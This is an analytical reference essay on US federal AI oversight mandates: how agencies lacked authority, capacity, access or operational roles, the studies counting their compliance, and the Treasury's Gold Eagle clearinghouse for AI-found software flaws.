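# AI oversight duties assigned to bodies that cannot carry them out

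## What a body needs to carry out an oversight duty

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the US Treasury thirty days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It gave a consulting role to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already directs the digital defence of civilian federal agencies.

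A law or order creates an oversight duty when it tells a body to test, supervise, certify or correct artificial intelligence (AI) systems or the companies that make them. Legislatures and presidents have created many such duties, including testing the most capable models, certifying products and looking into complaints. They assign them to government agencies, standards organisations, private auditors and sometimes contractors. The Treasury's clearinghouse is a borderline case because it handles flaws in software of every kind, but the order sets it up as part of the government's response to advanced AI. A mismatch arises when the body lacks something that the duty requires.

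### Four requirements

Legal authority is the power to demand information, set binding rules, inspect or punish. Capacity is the staff, skills, money and equipment available for the task. An agency whose hundred experts are all busy has little capacity for a new duty. Access is the ability to obtain the models, data or reports the task requires, or to enter the relevant premises. A body has an operational role if it already does the same kind of work and has the people, systems and working relationships in place.

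These categories are a working device for comparing cases, and neither the law nor the scholarship prescribes them. They partly overlap. For example, a statutory power to demand documents is a form of legal authority and also the most dependable way to get access. But a company may voluntarily share its model with an agency that has no power over it, and an agency with full legal powers may still lack access because it doesn't know which records to request.

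The June 2026 order illustrates three of the four gaps. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking abilities pass a set threshold, but the order disclaims any licensing or permit requirement, so the label alone gives nobody the legal authority to hold up a release. The agencies that would examine such a model before release get access only if its developer chooses to take part. Compared with CISA, the Treasury lacks an operational role. An older case shows missing capacity more clearly. *Toward a Theory of Policy Implementation* (Montjoy and O'Toole, 1979) describes a federal audit which found that the US housing department neglected the upkeep of houses it had acquired in the 1970s because its property specialists spent almost all their time on other duties.

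### What an executive order can give

Which of the four a body receives depends a good deal on whether a statute or an executive order assigns the duty. Congress can pass a statute that creates an agency, lets it issue subpoenas and fines, and funds it. An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the president's own officials. It has the force of law only where it draws on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). A president can therefore tell an agency to use its existing powers sooner or differently, or tell several agencies to cooperate, but cannot give an agency a power to inspect private companies that neither the Constitution nor any statute supplies. A later president can also generally revoke the order, which makes it an unreliable basis for an agency that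 needs years to build up a staff.

An agency can usually object before a presidential order gives it a job it cannot do. In the usual procedure, as Richards describes it, the White House budget office sends a draft to the agencies concerned for comment, and Justice Department lawyers check its legality. But presidents have issued significant orders without these steps, and skipping them has no legal consequence.

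The limits on money are stricter. Congress decides when and on what terms public funds become available, and executive officials may not use their other powers to compel payments from the Treasury, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* explains. Most executive orders, including the June 2026 order, therefore state near the end that agencies are to carry them out "subject to the availability of appropriations". The June order also tells the budget office to find out whether any existing grant programme has money to spare for developers of AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, and tells the federal personnel office to widen a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. Without new funds, an order can do little more than this to build capacity.

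Agencies short of staff can also look outside the government. *Public Functions and Private Resources* (2026), a law review essay, notes the long trend towards using contractors for government functions. It argues that outside resources do not let a president bypass Congress, because once the president controls them, they are subject to the legal limits on such resources. It also urges close scrutiny of regulatory settlements in which a company provides the government with free services. If that argument is right, a body that lacks capacity cannot simply get it from the industry it deals with.

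### Who answers when a duty goes undone

"Accountability" is the usual word here, but people use it for almost anything good about government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it narrowly enough to be useful, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a professional tribunal.

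Publishing a report does not meet this definition of accountability, because nobody in particular has to read it and respond. Consequences must also be possible, though they need not be fines or come from the forum itself. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose a failure and leave parliament to apply the pressure. Bovens argues that if no consequences are possible, an actor is merely providing information without being held to account.

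An executive order leaves few forums that can hold an agency to its duties. The June 2026 order ends by stating that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. If the Treasury misses its deadline, a hospital waiting for software patches cannot sue under the order. It can only hope that the president presses the Treasury secretary or that Congress holds a hearing.

Even a forum with real power may struggle to work out whom to call to account. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Bovens lists four ways forums try to deal with this. They can treat the whole organisation as one actor, which spares them from working out who did what. They can start at the top and let the minister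 or director take the blame. They can hold any member liable for everything, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or they can judge each official by what that official did, which is the fairest method but surely the most laborious.

All four presuppose a single organisation. Many oversight duties pass along a delivery chain, a sequence of bodies that may end in contractors. The simplest method is no longer simple there, because each organisation can say the next one is responsible.

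A mismatch makes things worse by supplying a ready excuse. On the standard view that Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, adopts, people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. An agency head without staff or powers can plead something like compulsion: nothing else was possible. Thompson does not let officials off so easily. Those who claim to have had no choice usually mean that they did not pick the range of options, and they still answer for what they did within it. (The head of an understaffed agency can at least report the shortage.)

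Thompson also considers the responsibility of the people who designed the arrangement, or who had the knowledge and power to repair it but did not. Since the designers too may be numerous or long gone, Thompson proposes appointing specific overseers now to watch an organisation's structure and recommend changes, so that someone can be held responsible for future failures. Thompson admits that this involves even more people. The overseers also need both independence and inside knowledge, but inside knowledge tends to come from years spent among the people they are supposed to watch.

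### Why long chains fail

Duties can go undone with nobody much at fault. The classic account is *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984, first published in 1973), which follows a US Economic Development Administration project in Oakland, California. The project was to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand, and hire minority workers. As *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole 2011) retells it, the money was there, local people seemed to be in favour, and there was little open conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed "the complexity of joint action", meaning that many participants had to give approvals and then stick to them.

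Suppose that a project needs *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and that each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of how the others went. The chance that the whole project succeeds is *pⁿ*. Five steps at 90% each give 0.9⁵, about 59%. Seventy steps at 95% each give 0.95⁷⁰, about 3%. At 95% a step, the odds drop below even at the fourteenth step, although no single participant looks like an obstacle.

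The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes participants get only one independent try at each step. If they can try twice at each of the seventy steps, with a 95% chance each time, the chance of success per step rises to 99.75% and the chance of completing all seventy rises to about 84%. If they instead combine the seventy agreements into ten packages, each with a 95% chance, the overall chance is about 60%. Early agreements may also make later ones more likely, and planners can trim the project so that it needs fewer agreements.

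Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, reviewed both the original model and Bowen's revision and argued that the probabilities have no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case of how programmes get carried out. O'Toole thinks that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the story after the fact. The figures are therefore no use as forecasts for any actual agency. The model still supports the more modest point that each extra approval is another place where a programme can fail, unless somebody can go back and try again.

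Bowen's remedy also works better for some failures than for others. A second attempt helps when the first failed by accident, such as through a missed meeting or a lost form. It helps much less when the body lacks legal authority, because later attempts will fail for the same reason. Multiplying the attempts' chances of failure assumes that they are independent, but a mismatch between the duty and the body's powers makes them likely to fail together.

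### Whether capacity follows the mandate

One serious argument for giving a duty to a body that cannot yet perform it is that legislatures seldom fund a task that nobody holds. Once a body has the duty, it has a reason to hire and a claim on the next budget, and the capacity comes later. Montjoy and O'Toole describe how this can work inside an agency. An agency with a new task and no money makes a token effort, records its difficulties, and uses the record to ask for funding. Staff who already wanted the change can also cite the mandate to tell reluctant colleagues that outsiders are forcing it on them.

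They compared such expectations with evidence from 191 reports by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. From these reports they selected 24 cases in which an agency's internal workings had hindered a mandate, and sorted them by whether the mandate gave specific instructions and whether it came with new resources.

| Type of mandate | What Montjoy and O'Toole expected | What the audits showed |
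|---|---|---|
| Vague, with resources | The agency follows its own goals | Four of seven cases fit; in the other three the agency did little |
| Specific, with resources | New routines, after a slow start | Agencies acted in five of six cases; the sixth had mixed results and too few staff |
| Vague, without resources | Little change | Little or no action in all four cases |
| Specific, without resources | Delay and low priority | Most of the seven cases fit |

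Coal dust regulation is the best case for assigning oversight duties early. A 1969 law set a numerical limit for dust in mines and required two departments to prescribe how and how often to collect samples. Funds and a dedicated enforcement agency followed in 1974. By 1975 the agency was monitoring mines and collecting fines. Auditors criticized some of its procedures but agreed that the air had improved.

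Other bodies were given mandates but never gained the capacity to carry them out. A 1970 act required the Interior Department to develop a long-term policy on non-fuel minerals but provided no funds. The department replied that all its programmes already furthered that policy, and officials told the auditors that their work had not changed. Executive Order 11478 called for programmes to help federal employees advance to better jobs, but 10 of the 19 agencies the auditors surveyed had set up nothing significant, and the other nine had not done enough. Funding can also arrive before a body is ready to use it. The health department was slow to write its rules for a new kind of health insurer, had to turn many applicants away, and was left with unspent funds that weakened its case for later budgets.

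These cases cannot show how often unfunded mandates fail, because the auditors generally did not investigate successes. They do suggest that the coal-dust duty was carried out because money was appropriated for it, and that without the money it might never have been. An early assignment of an AI duty can likewise be judged by whether the missing money, staff or powers were later provided, and how soon. The coal-dust law went about five years without funds, and a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, becomes obsolete well before that.

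## How often US agencies have carried out federal AI mandates

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, listed the 45 actions that two executive orders and one statute on AI required of federal bodies, then searched for public evidence that each had been carried out. They could confirm 12, or 27%.

### The first count

Executive Order 13859, from February 2019, was mainly about keeping the United States ahead in AI. It directed agencies to favour AI in their research budgets, share data and computing power, and plan how they would regulate the technology. Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, set nine principles for the government's own use of AI, including safety, accuracy and accountability, and directed agencies to publish inventories of the AI they used. The AI in Government Act of 2020 created a centre of AI expertise at the General Services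 Administration, which handles purchasing and property for other agencies. It also set deadlines for the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring.

Lawrence and colleagues went through the texts line by line and counted each instruction (an agency "shall publish", "shall review", "shall consider") as one requirement. Some requirements had deadlines, others required a product but set no date, and many required only continuing effort, such as giving priority to AI research. The researchers searched for evidence of implementation in October and November 2022. They marked a requirement as implemented if the product existed, even if it was late, or if public information strongly suggested that the work was under way. They marked it as not implemented if a deadline had passed with no public sign of the product,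 or if the evidence suggested failure. If the agency had no duty to report publicly and public information was missing or ambiguous, they marked the requirement as "not known".

| Instrument | Requirements | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
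| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

These figures come from the article's appendix. Its main text gives 11 implemented requirements, which does not fit the 27% beside it, and its abstract says "fewer than 40 percent", which is true but makes the result sound better than it was. (The rate for Executive Order 13859 alone was 39%.)

The 26 requirements marked "not known" affect the result more than the slip does. The true rate could be anywhere from 27%, if agencies carried out none of them, to 84%, if they carried out all of them. The method also detects some failures far more easily than others. All seven confirmed failures involved requirements with deadlines. Of the 19 requirements without one, 14 ended up as "not known", since it is hard to show that an agency failed to "consider" something.

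The statute had the worst record, with four of its six requirements unmet, although a statute is supposed to be a firmer basis for a duty than an order. But the four missed deadlines stem from two early failures. OMB had to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021, and without it agencies could not publish their plans for following that guidance, which were due by April 2022. Similarly, OPM had to give Congress a plan for a new category of AI jobs by May 2021 and create the category by July 2022. Giving every requirement equal weight therefore counts each early failure twice, and Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is open to criticism.

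The researchers checked compliance agency by agency for the two requirements that applied to many agencies. The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to post a plan setting out their authority over AI. Five of 41 had done so by November 2022, 18 months after the deadline. The Department of Health and Human Services named 11 statutes that might let it regulate AI and described four actions it was planning. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Transportation, whose agencies regulate the safety of cars and aircraft, posted nothing. The figure of 41 is an estimate because the order left a White House committee to decide which agencies it covered, and the committee published no list. The researchers asked one of its members but got no answer.

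Agencies had done somewhat better on the inventories. Of 220 agencies that the 2020 order might cover, 168 had no published entries, but many of those may not have used any AI. Among the 49 that an earlier study had found using AI or considering it, 23 (47%) had published nothing. The published inventories had odd gaps. Customs and Border Protection matches travellers' faces against photographs and runs a public website about doing so, yet its parent department's inventory omitted the system. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three offices, while another of its offices had claimed more than 60 AI projects.

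### Whether capacity was the cause

Lawrence and colleagues put much of the blame on shortages of technical expertise, staff and committed leadership. They cite an estimate that 60% of new machine learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2% into government. They also blame loosely drafted orders, which did not make clear which agencies they covered, exactly what counted as AI, or whether an agency with nothing to report had to say so.

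They allow for other explanations. The president signed the 2020 order after losing an election, so agencies may have doubted that it would last. Some may have thought AI had little to do with their real work.

The case that agencies lacked capacity is plausible but indirect, because the study measured what they published and inferred from it what they were able to do. The study also reports some evidence against this explanation. The researchers released their findings in December 2022, and by July 2023 at least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, had posted an inventory or an explanation. All eight are unlikely to have hired the missing experts in seven months. They probably could have done the work earlier and did it once somebody was checking.

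### More plans, little money

Agencies did much better with the next set of mandates, at least in publishing the required plans. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, and an OMB memorandum of March 2024 told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan for complying with the memorandum. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 of the 35 largest agencies (86%) had published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI by 20 October 2024. The paper compares this with the 12% that had posted plans under the 2019 order.

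That comparison slightly overstates the improvement in 2024, because the earlier group of 41 included small regulators such as the Federal Maritime Commission and the later figure leaves small agencies out. With those included, and subagencies counted as part of their parent departments, the 2024 rate was 64%. Compliance still improved. Only three of the 15 cabinet departments had posted a plan under the 2019 order, while all 15 published one in 2024, a few of them some weeks late.

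The appointments of chief AI officers are harder to judge. Eighty of 266 agencies had publicly named one, including 33 of the 35 largest. Of those 80 officers, 71 already held another senior job, most often chief information officer. In anonymous interviews, some officers said this was a practical choice given the deadlines and budgets, and that an insider already knew the agency's systems. Officers at larger agencies saw more value in a full-time post, because questions from Congress and the press took time from anyone doing two jobs. One interviewee thought the chief AI officers' council knew too little about AI.

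Few agencies requested much money for the new duties. In their fiscal year 2025 budget requests, 94 of the 266 agencies mentioned AI activities, and 60 gave them a separate line. The Defense Department requested $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer. The average request from other agencies for a chief AI officer's operations was $270,000, enough for perhaps one or two people. In its plan, the Commerce Department described AI governance as "broadly unfunded". Of the 42 agencies that published full plans, 25 had written guidance for their staff on generative AI, but only nine explained how they were implementing safeguards.

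The agencies filed promptly, perhaps because the product was a document, OMB supplied a template, and the White House was watching. Montjoy and O'Toole would have expected agencies to respond slowly to specific instructions that came without new money, and to give them low priority. Wang and colleagues warn of "compliance theater", in which agencies formally follow the rules but neglect the leadership the rules were meant to produce. They could assess only formal compliance, so they cannot say how much of the 86% was theater.

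### What the auditors counted

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), can question officials and request records that outside researchers never see. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 large civilian agencies. Ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Twenty of the agencies reported about 1,200 AI uses in total, most still at the planning stage, but only five gave complete information about every use. Two had listed systems they later decided were not AI.

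The same audit found failures in central government offices that help explain the failures elsewhere. OMB had not issued its guidance, and OPM had not created its job category. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy had never told agencies which of them had to write plans for regulating AI, so some of the 36 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues found without a plan may not have known they had to write one. GAO recommended that the office send out a list of the agencies required to write plans, but the office disagreed.

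GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One recommendation that GAO closed was for OMB to publish a roadmap of its coming AI guidance. OMB argued that Executive Order 14110 had made the roadmap unnecessary because the order already listed such guidance with deadlines. GAO agreed in July 2024, six months before President Trump rescinded the order.

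While the order was in effect, GAO reviewed 13 of the order's requirements on AI management and hiring, all due by the end of March 2024. Wang and colleagues report that GAO found all 13 fully implemented. Much of the gap between 13 out of 13 and 12 out of 45 comes from which requirements were selected. The 13 all had deadlines, and agencies did the work in the order's first months, when the White House was pushing for it.

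The 2025 report lists 94 current AI requirements that apply across the government or affect all of it, which the auditors drew from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. It also lists ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work. It does not assess how many of the 94 requirements agencies have met. Officials at OMB and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), two of the offices with the most government-wide duties, declined to meet with the auditors, though OSTP sent written comments. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actor to explain itself to a forum, which in this case was Congress's auditor.

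GAO's 2026 reports cover narrower questions. GAO selected ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts had identified in government use of AI, and found that OMB's guidance gave direction on two of them. GAO also found that the agencies it selected for a study of AI purchasing were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

### Staff

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Pentagon, comes closer to measuring a mismatch between duties and capacity. The Chief Digital and AI Officer is mainly responsible for ensuring that the military uses AI responsibly, and the auditors found that the office had trouble with both staffing and collaboration. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised positions by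 February 2026. The department was then reporting 378 uses of AI, and a strategy it had issued in January put speed first. This is evidence of missing capacity even without a missed deadline. A small budget request is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Defense was the only department that had asked for hundreds of millions.

The evidence about staff at the civilian agencies is only indirect. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined more than 56,000 federal advertisements for technical jobs since 2016 and found that just over 1,600, or slightly under 3%, mentioned AI. The yearly number rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, during a hiring drive under Executive Order 14110, but agencies posted only 160 advertisements for full-time AI roles between the start of 2025 and the study's publication in April 2026. Advertisements do not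 always lead to hires, and agencies may employ AI specialists under titles that do not mention AI. The government also cut its workforce in early 2025, when many of the new recruits were still on probation and easy to dismiss. Brookings could not establish how many of them left.

Meanwhile, the amount of AI to oversee has grown. Agencies reported 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, although clearer reporting instructions account for some of the increase. In 2025 they classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. OMB requires agencies to give details of testing, monitoring and appeals for these systems. Agencies did not provide all the required information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation.

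Contractors helped develop 72% of the systems in full operation for which agencies reported a developer. That share could be well off, because most entries in the 2025 inventories don't identify the developer. If it is roughly right, agencies need people who can judge contractors' work, even when the agencies build little themselves.

The Stanford count has also become harder to repeat. Brookings found that the government's AI.gov website no longer provides the names of chief AI officers, the compliance plans and the inventories in one place.

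### Why a completion rate does not measure mismatch

None of these studies counts mismatches, and a completion rate cannot stand in for such a count. Suppose that mismatched bodies hold a share *m* of all duties and complete a fraction *q* of them, while well-matched bodies complete a fraction *c* of theirs. The overall completion rate is then

*r* = (1 − *m*)*c* + *mq*, so *m* = (*c* − *r*)/(*c* − *q*).

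If the overall completion rate, *r*, is 27%, the rate that Lawrence and colleagues could confirm, then the share of duties held by mismatched bodies depends on how often each group completes its duties. If well-matched bodies complete 60% and mismatched bodies 10%, mismatched bodies hold 66% of the duties. If the rates are 30% and 20%, they hold 30%. All four group completion rates are invented, and the published counts provide no better estimates.

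Some agencies have failed to carry out tasks they were capable of. The Office of Science and Technology Policy did not send agencies a list of names, though doing so required no AI expertise or legal powers. Customs and Border Protection also left its task undone, though it had already described its face-matching system to the public. Conversely, an agency can appoint a chief AI officer who has another full-time job and no budget, and any count of appointments will still include that officer.

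Few of the 45 requirements in the 2022 count involved testing or supervising anyone's AI. Most were about plans, reports, research priorities and staffing. The count is therefore good evidence that agencies often neglect paperwork about AI, but only weak evidence about how they would handle a real oversight duty, which might be harder but might also get more attention.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers other countries but bears more directly on legal authority. It examined the laws, guidance and strategies of 19 countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a developer of frontier models. It found that almost every body that evaluates AI systems lacks the power to act on what it finds. This is fairly direct evidence of a gap in authority, at least where the body's duty includes correcting problems.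 The study also found that four in five of the governance bodies it mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI. This is weaker evidence, because a regulator with an old mandate may have broad powers and decades of experience. The study relies on legal texts, which can show what a body may do but seldom how many staff it has to do it.

### Nine tasks from one order

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the June 2026 order, number 14409, into nine tasks, each with a lead body and all but one with a due date. The table shows whether each lead body meets the four requirements. It was coded by hand for this reference, not by the Research Service. "Partly" means a body has what it needs for some of the task, or has it only if companies agree. "Unclear" means the order and the Research Service's analysis do not settle the point.

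| Task | Lead body | Due (2026) | Legal authority | Capacity | Access | Operational role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritise defence of military systems | Defense Department | 2 July | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Issue directives to civilian agencies; extend cyber tools to states and critical infrastructure | CISA | 2 July | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Yes |
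| Form the software-flaw clearinghouse | Treasury | 2 July | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No |
| Look for grant money for AI flaw detection | OMB | 2 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, with early access | National Security Agency | 1 August | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Design a voluntary framework for disclosing models | Treasury | 1 August | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No |
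| Widen a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists | OPM | 1 August | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritise prosecution of AI-aided hacking | Justice Department | None | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

CISA can bind civilian federal agencies with its directives, but a state government or a rural hospital can turn down its help. The Treasury scores "no" on the disclosure framework because the National Institute of Standards and Technology held the previous agreements for early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the order only has the lead bodies consult that institute. OMB gets four yeses because searching existing grant programmes for spare money is ordinary budget work.

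Two of the nine tasks, both at the Treasury, have a mismatch if that requires a "no", and four do if "partly" is enough. In all four, the body has to deal with people outside the federal government who are free to refuse. Someone else could reasonably code a voluntary scheme as needing no legal authority, but the same four tasks would still have gaps in access. The coding also depends on which body is treated as the lead. In the text printed in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA share the work on frontier models. Coded as a team, they would have more relevant experience than the Treasury alone, and only the clearinghouse would still have a "no".

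Eight of the nine entries in the capacity column are unclear, which makes it the weakest part of the exercise. The Research Service notes that the Treasury made no specific request for clearinghouse funds for fiscal year 2027, and that the order leaves open what resources the technical work will get. Resolving the unclear entries would require staffing figures like those available for the Pentagon's ten positions.

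A yes in every column of the table would not guarantee that the work gets done, either. OMB and OPM both rate well in the table, but both missed their deadlines under the AI in Government Act.

The Research Service's analysis of the new order lists the due dates but does not record whether the lead bodies met them. It is dated a week after five tasks fell due on 2 July 2026, and it predates the three deadlines of 1 August. Some of the work would also be hard for an outsider to check. Three tasks require a body to "prioritize" something, the model tests are classified, and the order does not require OMB to publish what it finds about grants. Under the rules that Lawrence and colleagues used, these five hard-to-check tasks would probably be classed as "not known". That is 56% of the nine tasks, compared with 58% of the requirements in 2022.

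## The US Treasury's clearinghouse for AI-discovered software flaws

One of the nine tasks in the June order was to set up a clearinghouse at the Treasury for software flaws that people find with AI. On 14 July 2026, twelve days after the deadline, the White House announced that it was operating under the name Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse collects reports of these flaws and tries to get the most dangerous ones fixed before hackers exploit them. CISA already had a programme that did this for software flaws of every kind.

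### How a flaw gets reported and fixed

Suppose a researcher discovers a way to take over the software that controls a town's water pumps. Announcing it at once would warn utilities that use the software, but it would also alert hackers. Researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker privately and keep quiet until there is a patch. Security specialists call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

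CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* has five steps. The agency collects reports of flaws from researchers, public sources and its own analysis, and checks that the flaws are real. It assesses the risk with the software's maker, works with the maker on a patch, and gives users time to install it. Finally, it publishes an advisory and an entry in the CVE catalogue, where each publicly known flaw has its own number.

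Researchers and software makers can handle many flaws without an outside coordinator. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures for decades. It is more likely to step in if the maker has not replied for about two weeks, if the flaw affects several makers' products, or if it could cause damage nationwide.

AI has strained this arrangement by making flaws much easier to find. Open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, often depends on volunteers. When Gold Eagle launched, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that these developers felt overwhelmed by AI-generated bug reports, some of them remarkably accurate. A correct report makes more work for a volunteer than a false one because someone has to write the fix. Attackers have the same tools, and Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that they can now turn a newly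 discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security firm Mandiant had found in March that patches arrived on average seven days after the attacks did.

Sorting the reports can keep a review team from falling behind, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 150 reports arrive each day and the team can review 100. The backlog grows by 50 a day, so after sixty days a new report has 3,000 ahead of it and waits a month. If software first discards 40% of the reports as duplicates or mistakes, only 90 a day reach the team and it starts to catch up. The people who write the patches benefit less, because they have fewer bad reports to read but just as many real flaws to fix.

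### What the government built

Section 2(d) of the order gave the clearinghouse three jobs: to coordinate scanning so that different teams do not search the same code, to find and validate flaws, and to coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. The Treasury had to do this "in voluntary collaboration" with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and power companies. The Treasury may have met the thirty-day deadline even though the announcement came later, because the order only required it to "form" a clearinghouse, and the White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking reports.

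According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior White House official told reporters at the launch that engineers from industry and government were working together to rank and fix flaws. Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, would help look for more.

A month later, in a fact sheet of 14 August, CISA described Gold Eagle more modestly, as "a software capability" for taking in, validating and deduplicating AI-enabled reports. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) explains that reports meeting CISA's criteria then become cases in VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. Researchers, software makers and coordinators have used this web platform to discuss flaws since 2020. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm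 Wiley Rein, adds that Gold Eagle should also get validated findings to software makers and operators faster. CISA may have been describing only its own share of the work, but the order called for a good deal more than a tool for sorting reports.

### From the Treasury to the water company

A report of the water-pump flaw could pass through half a dozen organisations. The Treasury is at the top, but accounts of its role differ. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes the Treasury as managing the clearinghouse with contributions from other agencies, while the Wiley Rein alert names the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers. When the clearinghouse launched, the administration had not specified who would run it from day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity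 vulnerability coordination* (2026). The order gives the Treasury secretary no power to make a company report or fix a flaw, and no authority over CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

CISA has stronger legal authority. A federal statute lets it receive information about flaws that affect critical infrastructure, and lets the Homeland Security secretary set procedures for coordinating disclosure. The June order expressly leaves such statutory powers intact. CISA cannot order a private company to write a patch, but it can threaten to disclose the flaw. If the maker does not respond, CISA may do so 45 days after first trying to make contact, whether or not a patch exists. AI has made such disclosure more dangerous, since attackers may need only minutes to exploit a published flaw.

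When Gold Eagle launched, CISA sponsored the VINCE platform, but Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the parent of CERT/CC, hosted it. The SEI is one of the federally funded research and development centres the US government uses for long-term technical work that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could do as well. A university, company or non-profit runs each centre under contract to a sponsoring agency, and other agencies can also pay for work there. The SEI's sponsoring agency is the Defense Department. These centres get closer access to government data than ordinary contractors do. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private firms.

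These terms suit a coordinator, because a software maker would hesitate to describe its unpatched flaws to a competitor. But the SEI can only ask a maker to respond, and it can employ only as many analysts as its sponsors pay for.

CISA also gets help from another federally funded centre, Idaho National Laboratory, which is best known for nuclear energy research. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how the laboratory's analysts check that a flaw is new, open a case, and put the researcher in touch with the maker.

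The government does not control the last two steps. A company or volunteer writes the patch, and then the water utility has to install it. Some operators of industrial systems cannot install patches because their equipment is custom-built, so they have to limit the danger in another way.

The table shows the formal position at the launch, as far as the order, the statute and ordinary lines of authority determine it.

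| Body | Whom it can give orders to | Who pays | Who can demand an explanation for an unread report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Its own staff | Congress, through existing Treasury funds | The president and Congress |
| CISA | Civilian federal agencies; contractors, within their contracts | Congress, through CISA's budget | The Homeland Security secretary and Congress |
| SEI, including CERT/CC | Its own staff | CISA for VINCE; the Defense Department as main sponsor | The agencies that fund it |
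| Software makers and maintainers | Their own staff, if they have any | The company, or often nobody | A company's customers; for a volunteer, nobody in particular |
| Infrastructure operators | Their own staff | The operator | Owners, customers and any sector regulator |

The researcher does not appear in the last column. If the pump report sits unread for three months, the researcher can log in to check its status but cannot demand a reply. The SEI, CISA and the Treasury would each have a partly valid defense. The SEI could point to the number of analysts its sponsors fund. CISA could say that the president put the Treasury in charge, and the Treasury could answer that disclosure cases belong to CISA.

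The flaw might still get fixed, because the researcher can go straight to the maker. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that nobody would take a flaw to the clearinghouse first, but that it would be somewhere to go when a flaw needs national coordination. Every approval was necessary in the Oakland project that Pressman and Wildavsky studied, but here a flaw can often be patched by another route if its report gets stuck. This limits how much the clearinghouse's speed can help or hurt.

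CISA has since shortened the chain by launching VINCE-NT, a replacement that it hosts and manages itself, on 17 September (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Officials at the July launch had mentioned a new platform built with the SEI's help, which two news reports call "VINTS". This was probably VINCE-NT. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, all reports to CISA must go through VINCE-NT after 17 November, although the old portal remains open for contacting the SEI.

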